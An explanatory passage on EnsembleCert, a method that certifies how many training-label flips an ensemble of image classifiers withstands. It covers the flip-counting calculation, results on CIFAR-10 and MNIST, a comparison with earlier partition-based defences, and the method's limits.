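These limits all assume that one poisoned sample gives the attacker full control of a model. EnsembleCert, a method by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, avoids this assumption for label flips by calculating how many flips it takes to change each model's vote.

The calculation is possible because an infinitely wide network behaves like a kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between the test input and each training sample. In the simplest version, with two classes and strong regularisation (a penalty that limits how closely the model fits individual samples), each training sample adds its similarity to the total for its label, and the prediction depends on these totals. Flipping a label moves that amount from one total to the other, so the attacker does best by flipping the most influential labels first. If the predicted class leads by 40 and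 no sample contributes more than 2, each flip reduces the lead by at most 4, and the attacker needs at least 11 flips to change the prediction.

EnsembleCert then finds the fewest flips that would change enough votes. In the dog example, cat must gain ten votes on dog to tie, which is enough to win. Five dog voters switching to cat would close the gap. If the five easiest to convert take 8, 9, 11, 12 and 15 flips, the attack needs 55 flips. The method also considers options that take fewer flips, such as moving a dog voter to a third class, which closes the gap by only one vote. If none of these lowers the total, the radius is 54 instead of 4.

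With such counts, dividing the data more finely can weaken the certificate. On CIFAR-10 with strong regularisation, the median number of certified flips fell from 219 with ten models to 173 with 1,000. On MNIST it fell from 356 with 12 models to 82 with 1,200. With weak regularisation the trend reversed, because a few flips could change a model's vote even when its subset was large.

These figures are not a record for label flips, because Levine and Feizi's variant of DPA for trusted images had already reached a median of 392 on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 models and the standard black-box argument. That variant used the same kind of pre-learned image features but a different classifier. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also take their median over correctly classified images only, which makes it higher than a median over the whole test set would be. Their result therefore does not show that a few stable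 models are more robust than the best large ensemble.

A stable enough learner may not need an ensemble. A single model trained on all of CIFAR-10 still had some certified predictions at 1,000 label flips, 2% of the training set, whereas an ensemble of 1,000 black-box models can certify nothing beyond 500 flips. In distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, a single model still certified close to 80% of test images at a number of flips where the best ensemble certified none.

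The calculation covers only label flips, and its results are exact only for infinitely wide networks. The defender must trust the images, which also supply the pre-learned features. For ensembles with more than two classes, the calculation gives upper and lower bounds, which nearly coincide. With one of the two types of base model, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took about 5 seconds to 2 minutes on average, depending on the number of models.

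Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tried ordinary finite networks, using a different method to bound how far flipped labels could move the trained parameters. This also improved on the black-box certificate, but the networks were linear classifiers and the computation was practical only for small ensembles. The step that combines the models would work just as well with each model's counts for other attacks, such as small changes to training images, but there is still no efficient way to compute those counts.
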